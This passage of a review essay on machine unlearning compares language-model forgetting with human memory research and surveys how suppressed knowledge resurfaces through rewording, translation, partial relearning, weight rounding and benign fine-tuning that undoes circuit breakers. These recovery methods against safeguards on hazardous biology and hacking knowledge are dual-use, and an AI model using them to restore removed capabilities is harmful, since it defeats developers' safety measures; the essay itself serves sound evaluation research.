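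Ren and colleagues define unlearning more broadly, to include both methods meant to remove knowledge and methods meant to keep the model from revealing it. They classify methods by what the designers intended, so they put gradient ascent and NPO in the first group, although they believe that gradient ascent ends up suppressing knowledge. They also defend suppression as a practical aim, because nobody can yet guarantee removal from a large model, attempts at removal often harm other abilities, and many developers need only a model that does not produce the material in normal use.

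The two papers' positions are closer than their terms suggest. Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping a model from revealing something is valuable and often sufficient. They also accept that few developers can afford to retrain a large model for comparison, and propose using the best available substitute and disclosing that it is one. They would even tolerate "unlearning" as a general term if researchers added a qualifier and tested whether it was accurate. Their objection, which applies whatever the methods are called, is to researchers setting out to delete data and then measuring only whether the model stopped answering.

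The retraining standard suits a request to delete someone's records, because the request concerns particular data, but it suits hazardous knowledge less well. If the same facts appear in documents outside the forget set, a retrained model will still learn them, and an unlearned model that matched it would be no safer. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that retrained models can retain such facts, and regard preventing models from giving them in answers as a separate problem. Lee and colleagues use a definition that fits hazardous knowledge better, based on how well a model performs the unwanted task after someone has deliberately tried to restore that ability by further training.

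## From human forgetting to predictions about models

The research on people suggests an argument about unlearned models:

1. Some human forgetting leaves the memory trace largely intact.
2. A surviving trace affects the results of certain tests, even when the person cannot recall the memory from its usual cue.
3. Some unlearning methods change how readily a model produces information more than they change what it stores.
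4. Tests of the same kind should therefore reveal the information that those methods leave behind.

There is good evidence that memory traces survive when people are told to forget a whole list, because they usually recognize its words just as well as people told to remember it do. The evidence is less clear for the think/no-think task, where small losses on recognition and indirect tests suggest that suppression may weaken the trace a little. The argument requires only that the trace survive, even if weakened. It also doesn't depend on retrieval inhibition, since forgetting caused by a change of context would leave the trace in place too.

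The claim about tests holds only for some tests, and which ones work depends on why recall failed.

Evidence that unlearning methods leave some knowledge behind has to come from models, not from experiments on people. One bilingual model, for example, seemed to have forgotten Korean but relearned it much faster than an English model could learn it. Retraining without the forget set should leave none of that knowledge behind, so researchers have to test each method separately.

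Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the tests work for reasons that apply to language models as well as brains. A new cue may help a person because it reaches the memory by another route, but a model may have no other route to the fact. The argument is strongest for relearning part of the material, because the mathematical explanation of its effect applies to any system that stores many items in the same connections.

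### Six reasons for a failure to recall

A person may fail to recall something for at least six reasons. The table lists the predictions that follow from each. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences, and the others are based on definitions, published theories or results.

| Reason | Old cue | New cue | Restored context | Relearning a part | Relearning speed | Indirect measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
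| Never encoded | Fails | Fails | No help | Rest stays unknown | Same as new material | No effect |
| Trace weakened | Poor recall | Poor recall | Slight help* | Rest improves or worsens, depending on the damage | Faster than new material | Reduced effect |
| Item inhibited | Poor recall | Poor recall | Little help* | Rest stays poor* | Faster than new material | Reduced effect |
| Cue link overridden | Poor recall | Normal recall | Little help* | Rest stays poor* | Faster than new material* | Normal effect |
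| Context changed | Poor recall | Poor recall | Recall improves | Rest improves | Faster than new material* | Normal effect* |
| Answer withheld | No answer | No answer* | No answer* | No answer* | Immediate, if the person cooperates* | Normal effect, though people can reduce it |

Some of these predictions are uncertain. For instance, in the interference model of Tomlinson and colleagues, a competing response can harm recall from a new cue as well as the old one. Weakening and inhibition would also produce nearly the same results, so these tests would rarely tell them apart. That hardly matters to someone who wants information removed from a model, because the information survives in both cases.

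The evidence on relearning speed is weaker than it looks. Geiselman and Bagheri (1985), in *Repetition effects in directed forgetting*, asked people to remember some words on a list and forget others, then tested them on the whole list. When people saw the list again and were asked to remember every word, their recall improved more for the words they had first tried to forget. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008), in *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, found a similar effect for words that people had forgotten because they practised recalling related ones. But seeing a list again may simply improve recall more for poorly learned words, so showing that a trace survived requires a control such as Nelson's shuffled pairs.

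Applying the table to models requires further inference. For Basil Al-Kuwaiti, the invented author whose father is a florist, the old cue is the question used in unlearning. A new cue could be a translation of that question, or a different question, such as whether either of his parents sells flowers. To restore the context, a researcher might supply the rest of his biography without the parents' jobs. Partial relearning means training the model on some of the forgotten answers and testing it on others. An indirect measure could be whether the model still assigns "florist" a higher probability than other jobs, even though it gives a different answer.

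The retrained reference model corresponds to a person who never encoded the material, and a filter around an unchanged model to a person withholding an answer. A model trained to say "I don't know" to particular questions resembles a person whose cue now leads to another response. If so, rewording the question should bring the answer back, unless the training has also taught the model to refuse the new wording. RMU, which pushes the activations for every forgotten text towards the same meaningless point, has no close human counterpart, though like a change of context it affects many items through a single cause. Gradient ascent could fit several rows of the table, and the table doesn't let us predict which one.

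### How relearning a part can restore the rest

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 pairs of random ten-bit patterns. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained only ten pairs and tested the other 90. Because the patterns were random, the retrained pairs contained no information about the others.

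The network had stored all 100 pairs in the same weights. Learning the five new pairs had shifted those weights, and retraining on some of the old pairs pushed the weights back towards values that had worked for all the old pairs. Hinton and Plaut compare this to a camera that has gone out of focus. Comparing a blurred photograph with an earlier sharp one of the same scene shows how to correct the blur, and the same correction sharpens photographs of other scenes.

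The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a linear network, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Let **w** be the trained weights and **b** the input for one item, so that the correct output is **w**·**b**. Random damage **v** changes the weights to **w** + **v**, and the output becomes

(**w** + **v**)·**b** = **w**·**b** + **v**·**b**

The error is therefore **v**·**b**. If the damage changes each weight independently, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²‖**b**‖², where ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**.

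Suppose the network now relearns a set of other items, *A*, until it gets them all right. This training can change the weights only along combinations of *A*'s inputs, which mathematicians call the span of *A*. It removes the part of the damage that lies in the span and leaves the rest alone. If *P* is the projection onto the span and *I* is the identity matrix, the remaining damage is (*I* − *P*)**v**. The error on **b** becomes

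(*I* − *P*)**v** · **b** = **v** · (*I* − *P*)**b**

and its expected square is σ²‖(*I* − *P*)**b**‖². Dividing this by the expected squared error before relearning gives

share of squared error remaining = ‖(*I* − *P*)**b**‖² / ‖**b**‖²

Only the part of **b** outside the span of *A* still contributes to the error. If **b** is orthogonal to every input in *A*, the share is 1 and relearning *A* doesn't help. If **b** is a combination of *A*'s inputs, the share is 0 and the network recovers the item completely.

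With 100 weights and 40 relearned items whose inputs point in random directions, the span covers 40 of the 100 dimensions and contains 40% of **b**'s squared length on average. The expected squared error on **b** therefore falls by 40%. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) proved this for networks with at least as many weights as items. The benefit is not guaranteed. In a network with two weights and two items, relearning one item helps the other only 68% of the time, but in large networks that relearn a fixed share of their items, some benefit is almost certain. The items need not be related. Stone and Jupp write that "relearning unicycling could improve your French" if the same neurons stored both skills and you had forgotten both.

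A network that never learned **b**'s answer learns nothing about it from *A* if the answer is arbitrary. Its squared error may still fall, because repairing random damage makes its outputs less erratic. The correlation between outputs and right answers across many items is a better check. Suppose the damage adds errors that vary as much as the answers themselves. After a 40% reduction in squared error, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.79 in a network that once knew the answers and stays at zero in one that never did.

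Learning some items can improve a network's performance on others that it has never learned. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, used simulated evolution to select networks that performed well on 20 items after learning only ten of them. This selection prepared the networks' weights so that learning those ten for the first time could also improve performance on the ten they had never been taught. Related text in the retain set might prepare a language model's weights in a similar way, so the retrained reference model should go through the same relearning test.

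### Overlap and the kind of damage

With 1,000 weights instead of 100, relearning 40 random items would reduce the error on the others by only 4%. The effect may still matter in a language model with billions of weights, because questions about the same person overlap, whereas random inputs in a large network hardly do. Hinton and Plaut's inputs overlapped because each digit was 0 or 1, so any two patterns usually shared several 1s. They calculated that in a simple network with such inputs, retraining half of 100 items would at first improve each of the others 94% as much as the retrained ones. Retraining only ten would improve the others 77% as much, by the same formula. Neither figure depends on the number of weights, though the benefit fades as retraining continues.

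Unlearning also differs from random damage. Suppose that, in a linear model, the input for each forgotten question has one part shared by all the questions and an equally large part of its own, and that unlearning has damaged only the response to the shared part. If the separate parts do not overlap, relearning *k* questions reduces the error on every other question to 1/(*k* + 1) of its previous size. Relearning nine questions would remove 90% of the error on the others, whether there were ten others or 10,000. A method that suppresses a whole subject through one common change should therefore be easy to reverse with a few examples. This calculation is only a guide for real networks, because they are not linear and training changes their internal representations as well as their outputs.

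Other kinds of damage can make partial relearning harmful. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp shrank all of a linear network's weights towards zero by the same proportion. Relearning some items then worsened the network's performance on the others, on average. Relearning added back the relearned items' share of the weights, which added unrelated amounts to the outputs for the other items.

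Yet the shrunken network had not lost any answers. If every weight falls to 40% of its former value, so does every output, and multiplying the outputs by 2.5 restores them all. Relearning a few facts would not reveal that the others were still there. Lee and colleagues damage an unlearned model before repairing it, and their procedure also shrinks the weights, with a little added noise. So if relearning a few facts fails to recover the others, that is only weak evidence that the damage removed them.

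### Partial relearning in people

Hinton and Plaut predicted that people would show the same effect, but knew of no well-controlled experiment that had tested this. They also acknowledged that the effect might not appear, because networks that have learned unrelated items thoroughly tend to store them in different units, and because the relearned answers might compete with the others at recall.

James Stone and two colleagues tested the prediction in 2001. People learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them over time, and then relearned a portion. Their memory for the other positions also improved, more than in a control condition that Stone and Jupp compare to learning new items. This fits the network model, but the relearned letters may also have served as landmarks for the rest. Stone and Jupp mention an experiment in which people who saw some words from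 a row recalled the others better when the words they saw were in their original places. Stone and Jupp's networks have no obvious equivalent of this effect.

Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew*, tested four computer models that store each item separately and add it to existing memories. These models predict that relearning some items should impair memory for the others, and a new study broadly supported this prediction. Brains may not store everything the way Hinton and Plaut's network did, or competition between items may hide the benefit to those that weren't relearned.

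The Regensburg experiments suggest that the outcome depends on why people forgot. In *The Two Faces of Selective Memory Retrieval*, Bäuml and Dobler (2015) largely followed Bäuml and Samenieh's procedure with part-list cues, but some students restudied ten of the 15 words before the test, while others did arithmetic. All then tried to recall the other five. After being told to forget, students who had done arithmetic recalled 23.8% of the five words, and those who had restudied recalled 41.3%. After being told to remember, both groups recalled 40.6%.

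Restudying part of the forgotten list therefore brought recall of the rest back to about the level of a remembered list, without lowering recall of the remembered list. This conflicts with *Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition*, in which people seemed to recover only the words they saw again. The students in Regensburg restudied two thirds of the list, twice, so a smaller reminder might not have had the same effect.

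Bäuml and Dobler also found that restudying part of a list helped people recall the rest after 48 hours of ordinary forgetting. In *Selective memory retrieval can revive forgotten memories*, Bäuml and Trißl report that recalling some items can bring back others lost over time. Both papers attribute the benefit to recovering the context in which people learned the material. If a few words bring back the rest, the rest were still in memory, but people may have forgotten them without trying to. The closest match among the network calculations is damage to a part that all the items share, which here would be the original context.

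### Differences between people and models

In the think/no-think task, people suppress a memory when its cue appears, and they can stop suppressing it when the experimenter changes the instructions. Most unlearning methods change the model's weights before anyone asks the question. When someone later asks about Basil's father, the model runs the same kind of computation as for any other question. It may have learned to refuse, but the refusal comes from its weights, not from a separate effort that it can stop making.

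Time also affects people and models differently. A forgotten word may come back to a person without help as their mood and surroundings change and they learn other things. A model's stored weights stay the same until someone changes them. If a deployed model starts giving a forgotten answer, the cause must be something like a new prompt, further training, a change to the surrounding software, or randomness in how the model selects words.

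Models are much easier to test than people. Once people have seen a word on a recognition test, the experimenter cannot know how they would have done on a later test without seeing it. With a model, researchers can give each test to a fresh copy, so relearning on one copy does not affect the results from another. They can also compare the model's weights and activations before and after unlearning. For small models, they can build the retrained reference model, which has no counterpart in psychology.

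The effects also differ in size. People who suppress a word or try to forget a list usually still recall most of what they otherwise would, while developers usually want a model to fail on nearly all the material it is meant to forget. A theory that explains why people forget one or two extra words may not explain such a large loss, and stronger interventions may damage storage in ways that telling a person to forget does not.

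### The objection that psychology adds nothing

Machine-learning researchers could design all these tests without reading any psychology. The retraining standard already implies that an unlearned model should relearn no faster than one that never had the information. Anyone checking whether a model still has a fact will think of rewording the question. The linear-network calculation needs only algebra.

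In *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, Tan and Gong (2025) argue that developers should accept requests to remove knowledge as well as particular training data, partly because people often forget details while keeping general concepts. A model might, for example, lose the ability to recognize a breed of dog but still recognize dogs. They also warn that a model may refuse to name something but still reveal knowledge of it through indirect reasoning, a warning that makes sense without any evidence from human memory.

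Tan and Gong consider the objection that models need not work like brains. They answer that ideas from research on cognition have helped machine learning before, and cite a training method based on forgetting and relearning. Such precedents are a reason to look to psychology for ideas, but they are not evidence that any particular idea will work on a language model.

Comparing models with human forgetting helps researchers interpret combinations of results. Suppose one model reveals forgotten answers when someone rewords the questions, but relearning some answers does not restore the others. A second model fails on every rewording, but relearning a few answers restores the rest. A test that only checks whether any information remains would not distinguish them, because both models still have it. The table suggests that unlearning changed the first model's response to particular questions,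 while in the second a single change suppressed the whole subject. Training on more varied questions might fix the first problem but probably not the second.

Researchers could test this use of the table by building models with a known fault, such as a refusal tied to one wording or a single change that suppresses a whole subject, and checking whether the tests identify it. If the results did not match the predicted patterns, the human categories would be a poor guide to models, even if some individual tests still worked.

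## Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearned knowledge often comes back when developers have only adjusted a model that already had it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information by changing the questions, by training the model on other facts, and by storing its weights less precisely. Models that never learned the material are much harder to retrain on it, and so are new models trained to imitate one that has unlearned it.

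### New wordings

The easiest test is to ask in another way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite an evaluation of the model that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Changing the format of the questions was enough to recover some of the information. This fits a cue that now leads to another response, since the training replaced the books' distinctive expressions with generic ones.

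The experiment on wording in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* used 40 prompts that a model ought to refuse. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They trained six copies of Llama-3.2-3B on all of these, each in a different order, then used gradient ascent to make one compliant answer less likely. In four copies, only that answer became less likely (superficial forgetting), while in the other two, both compliant answers did (deep forgetting). The difference was clear after ten passes through the data.

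None of the accounts of human forgetting fits this superficial forgetting well. The prompt still leads to the unwanted content, and the model has only become unlikely to word it in one particular way. Deep forgetting could mean that the content itself has weakened, or that the model has learned to avoid a whole class of answers. The experiment used one small model, so the four-to-two split is weak evidence of how common each kind is elsewhere.

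All six copies had learned the same material and gone through the same unlearning, so the order of training made the difference. The paper proves that order can matter in a linear model. Suppose two models learn the same data in different orders and end up with weights that differ by **d**₀. Gradient ascent pushes each model away from the right answers, and it pushes harder the further away the model already is. After *t* steps, the difference is

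**d**ₜ = (*I* + *M*)ᵗ **d**₀

where *I* is the identity matrix and *M* depends on the inputs in the forget set and the size of each step. Along the directions of those inputs, the difference keeps growing by a constant factor. At 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to the same retrained reference model. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so adding a retain term might avoid the problem.

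The researchers also tested larger models, with up to 14 billion weights, and had them unlearn their standard refusals. In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last, which none of the accounts of human forgetting predicts. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals in the first of four training stages, but by only 2.9 if in the last.

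### Other languages

Translation changes the cue but not the fact. Lizzo and Heck's October 2026 study tested a Llama 3 model that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors in English. The model passed the comparison with the reference model in every version tested except Hindi script.

That failure was narrow. The test measures the largest gap between two distributions of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gap below about 0.09 passes. Based on a rough calculation from the published *p* values, the gap in Hindi fell from 0.31 before unlearning to 0.10 afterwards, while the gap in English fell from 0.29 to 0.07. Unlearning in English had therefore removed most of the gap in Hindi too.

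Unlearning in Hindi carried over less well. The model passed in Hindi script, but the gap in Italian fell only from about 0.31 to 0.19. Another model, Aya 23, unlearned the authors in English. It then passed in Chinese written with Latin letters but failed on the same words in Chinese characters. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since bilingual reviewers approved more than 93% of the sampled items in every version.

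The results suggest that forgetting can involve both weights the languages share and weights specific to one language. When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared part, the model forgot in all the languages, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language. If each fact were a single memory with several routes to it, overriding the English route should have left the other routes intact. Unlearning in English may have reached more of the shared part because the model was better at English to begin with, but Lizzo and Heck did not test this. They also tested only one unlearning method, on made-up facts, so the pattern may differ for real people who appear in a model's pre-training data.

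*FAME* cites earlier work in which unlearning also failed to carry over between languages. According to that work, people could still get sensitive information by asking in a less common language.

### What a relearning test has to control for

A relearning test trains the unlearned model again and checks whether it regains the information faster or more widely than a model never trained on that information learns it. Suppose an unlearned model answers 10% of the forgotten questions, and brief training on those questions raises this to 80%. If the comparison model improves just as much, the training taught the answers. If the comparison model reaches only 30%, most of the unlearned model's gain came from something it had kept. The comparison model serves as the baseline, as the new list did in Ebbinghaus's experiments.

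Without this control, a loss of forgetting is hard to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that a language model judge scored at 0.97 out of 1 on TOFU for forgetting two authors and remembering the rest, compared with 0.64 for NPO. After one pass of training on the forget set, the results of both BLADE and a rival method got worse. But the forget set contains the answers, so the decline alone does not show that either model had retained them after unlearning.

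In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors and were then trained on the forget set again. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly regained the answers. The paper's own method slowed this relearning, but it was still faster than in a model retrained without the forget set. This faster relearning, known as savings, suggests that even the best of the unlearned models had kept something. It cannot show whether unlearning had weakened the facts or only blocked them, because a surviving trace could speed relearning in either case.

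Slow relearning can also be misleading. If unlearning has damaged a model's general ability to learn, the model will relearn the forgotten facts slowly even if it still holds them. Some methods deliberately make further training harder, which also slows relearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore measures both how well forgetting survives later training and how well the model can learn new tasks. Its method applies the same recorded training update to the unlearned model and to a fixed reference copy, then trains the two to agree about retained material. It also runs short learning trials before selecting which version to release. A test with comparable new facts would serve the same purpose as the shuffled pairs Nelson gave his subjects.

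### Recovering facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger randomly divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth, so that retraining wouldn't teach it the test answers. One set paired 20th-century events with their years. Learning the year of one event gives a model almost no help with another, so a large improvement on the fifth group had to come from knowledge the model still held.

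By their strict definition, a model has lost a fact only if its weights share no information with the right answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has lost this fact, its weights should be the same, apart from chance differences, as they would have been if the right answer had been 1949. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so they use accuracy on the fifth group as an estimate.

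The model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. To make sure that the model was not just forgetting one format, the researchers used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

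with both accuracies measured on the fifth group. For facts that the model had learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on other material. Allowing more damage did not help much. With RMU, the forgotten years came back even after accuracy on retained material had fallen to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four choices scores 25% on average. If the original model scored 60% and the recovered model scored 53%, the recovery rate would be 53/60, or 88%. But the recovered model would have 28 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 80%.

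Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining could not teach the missing answers. They invented people with random birthdays, took a model that had never seen any of them, and trained it on four of the five groups. Its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%.

To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that certainly had some. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they kept that half fixed, so the birthdays stayed stored there, and trained the second half to forget some of them. Accuracy on those birthdays dropped to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

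Ordinary unlearning of the birthdays gave a different result. Most of the held-out birthdays came back after RMU, but after gradient difference or training on false answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so later training can easily remove them. If so, tests with invented facts, including TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

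This does not contradict the quick relearning that TOFU reports. That test trained models on the answers themselves, and a trace of a fact may be strong enough to speed up relearning it but too weak to bring it back when the model relearns other facts.

The results for pre-trained facts best fit the context-change account, in which relearning part of the material restores the rest. Unlearning seems to have made one broad change to the network that affected all the facts. If it had inhibited each fact separately, the fifth group would have stayed hard to recall. The birthdays that stayed lost may have been weakened or actually removed, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The test could also miss facts that unlearning had hidden one by one in different parts of the network.

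### Which further training brings facts back

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) later examined what the broad change might be. It reports that existing methods mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the few directions that account for most of the variation. Relearning easily reverses those changes. When the researchers altered the minor components instead, less of the knowledge came back. This fits the linear calculation for partial relearning, because a few examples can easily repair damage to something that many facts share.

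Retraining can restore forgotten facts even when the new text is about a different subject. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had concluded that the effect of retraining depended mainly on the text's topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) separates topic from sentence form. Training on text about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten facts, but training on sentences about other people in the same format did. For TOFU, this would mean that training on a question about Carmen Montenegro's father could do more to restore the model's knowledge of what Basil Al-Kuwaiti's father did for a living than training on a prose biography of Basil would.

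This again loosely resembles context change, with the form of the question as the context. But when people restudy part of a list and recover the rest, they usually learned all the words on the same occasion, and nobody thinks the context they had lost was the grammar of the test question.

Recovery is not always complete. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that had unlearned material so that they could act as novice students. Teaching improved their accuracy however much they had unlearned, and dialogue with an AI coach worked better than fixed training material. But they did not return to the original model's level, and the shortfall was larger when they had unlearned 30 to 50% of the material. The memory trace may have been weakened, or the teaching may have been too short. The paper interprets the improvement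 as a sign that the knowledge had been suppressed, but a model that never had the knowledge would also improve with teaching.

### Rounding the weights

Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. This rounding, called quantization, gives the model no new information, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can undo unlearning. They had a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, gave it the openings of passages, and scored how closely its continuations matched the books. The table shows the scores with the weights at full precision and after rounding to 8 and 4 bits.

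| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, also trained on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, also trained on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changed predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

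Rounding barely affected the retrained model, so rounding alone does not make a model better at reciting the novels. The unlearned models must have kept the wording. The score for gradient ascent alone stayed at zero only because the method had made the model useless. At full precision, models unlearned with methods that tried to protect other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit rounding.

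Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the changes. To protect other abilities, developers unlearn with very small adjustments, and rounding can swallow them. When a model's weights are rounded to *N* bits, they move to the nearest multiple of

step = largest weight / 2^(*N*−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 200. (Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter.) The step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 with 4 bits, and the change disappears. With 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change remains. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise explains that if enough weights round to the same values as before unlearning, the rounded unlearned model is practically the same as the rounded original.

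This explanation is probably incomplete, because a small change still carries some weights across the boundary between two rounded values. If weights fall at random between the boundaries, a change of 3 moves about 12% of them to the next value, 25 away, so the average change is still 3. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead treats rounding as a small disturbance to all the weights. If a model appears to have forgotten only while its weights stay within a narrow range, a small change in any of many directions could bring the knowledge back.

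On a benchmark made from BBC news articles, that paper's unlearned models retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and 54% after 4-bit rounding. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the same benchmark, a model retrained without the articles still scored 52% as high as the original on questions about them. If the two papers' scores are comparable, the 54% is less alarming, because a model trained without the articles would score about the same. The 13% is then the odd result, because a model that scores far below that level has probably learned to avoid the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the unlearned models whose training included protection for other abilities did recover more than the retrained model knew, scoring between 50 and 54 after rounding, compared with 36 for the rounded retrained model.

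No account of human forgetting predicts that making memory less precise would recover lost items. Distraction can weaken people's forgetting of a list, but it does so by interfering with their effort to forget, and an unlearned model has no separate forgetting process to disrupt.

Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better, so Zhang and colleagues tried concentrating them in the parts of the network most involved with the forgotten text. One version of gradient ascent then scored 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after it, but with another version the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

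### Filtered training data

A model that never learned something has nothing to recover. To test how much protection this gives, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models, which were trained on little or no text about hazardous biology, with models that were trained on such text and then underwent circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations for unwanted text. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well.

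The researchers first had to improve the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions. They removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and they also tested models on each answer without showing the alternatives.

Researchers trained models on scientific text about a subject that had been filtered out of their original training data. The models substantially resisted learning the subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the comparison methods withstood. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resemble a person who never encoded the material and so would be learning it for the first time.

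In another test, the researchers continued training the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subject, so the articles had evidently not taught it. But the same training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The models with circuit breaking must therefore have still contained the knowledge, and a company that fine-tuned such a model for a harmless purpose could bring it back by accident. Associative interference would predict the opposite, since new learning normally adds competitors to old memories. None of the other accounts of human forgetting obviously explains the result either.

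Filtered models can still use information given in a prompt. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer a question even when given a passage containing the answer, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood both further training and a helpful passage. The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data. This was not clearly better than filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the vocabulary of biology.

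Filtering seems to work less well for a broad skill. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model, because it planned to publish the weights. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

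The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 came without the removed material. Finding flaws in software draws on general programming ability, which the model needed for its other work. Kimi K3.1 Pro also builds on Kimi K3, so cuts to the later training could not remove what the earlier model had learned. The model learned much of the skill from material that nobody had marked for removal, so this is not a case of forgotten knowledge coming back, and no account of forgetting fits it.

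### Distillation into new weights

Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only one, and it then relearned Korean quickly. This is the closest machine counterpart to Nelson's forgotten pairs. Models that had forgotten multiplication and division also relearned them quickly, and relearning was quick at every learning rate the researchers tried. A surviving trace explains this well, but the result does not show what had kept the trace from affecting the predictions.

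The student that started from random weights showed no such savings, as expected if it had never encoded the material. When the teacher was instead a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning, in some tests the student relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Some methods aim to make unlearning withstand further training while using less compute than training a new model. Lee and colleagues tested two. One looks for weights at which small changes have little effect, and the other adds noise to the model's representations of unwanted text. Both lost much of their effect when relearning was extended from 40 steps to 500. Deeb and Roger also tested the second method and recovered as much knowledge from the unlearned model as they could get by training the original.

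Partial distillation, which damages an unlearned model and then repairs it, resisted relearning better than these methods in the experiments on language and arithmetic. With Google's Gemma-2-2B and more realistic material, it slowed relearning in every setting, but other methods balanced lasting forgetting and general ability about as well. The evidence that distillation removes knowledge durably is therefore strongest for small models that the researchers had trained themselves.

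### When suppression is enough

Many of these tests require access to a model's weights, which most users don't have, so suppression may be enough to protect something like a songwriter's lyrics. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. But they prefer to remove it, because resistance to clever prompts is hard to measure and developers have tended to overestimate it.

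Ordinary access includes many ways of asking. A user who asks in Hindi or rewords a question is not attacking the model. Lizzo and Heck argue that, even when wider testing costs too much, passing a fixed test supports a claim only about that test and does not show that a person's information is inaccessible.

The company may also undo the suppression itself. Rounding the weights to save money or fine-tuning the model for a new product could restore knowledge that seemed to be missing in an earlier test. A developer who relies on suppression therefore needs to test the exact version that people will use.

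Control over access can also make filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database that the model could search only for trusted users. None of this helps once the weights are public, because anyone can then round or retrain their own copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

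## Can one detect that a model has unlearned something?

A developer may want to know whether forgotten information is still inside a model, while an outsider may want to know whether anyone has made the model unlearn something, and the answers can differ. A model behind a filter still holds all its information, but its weights show no sign of unlearning because nobody has changed them. A model ruined by gradient ascent shows obvious signs of unlearning even if the information is gone.

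### Reading hidden activations

A linear probe tries to read an answer from the activations a model computes while processing a question. For each possible answer *k*, it calculates

score(*k*) = **w**ₖ · **h** + *b*ₖ

where **h** is the list of activations, and a researcher fits **w**ₖ and *b*ₖ on questions with known answers. The probe chooses the answer with the highest score. To find out whether a model still holds the jobs of the parents in TOFU, a researcher could train a probe on some parents and test it on others. The jobs are arbitrary, so the probe cannot work out that Basil Al-Kuwaiti's father is a florist from what other fathers do. It has to find this in the activations. The researcher should also train a probe on the retrained reference model, in case the wording of the questions gives something away.

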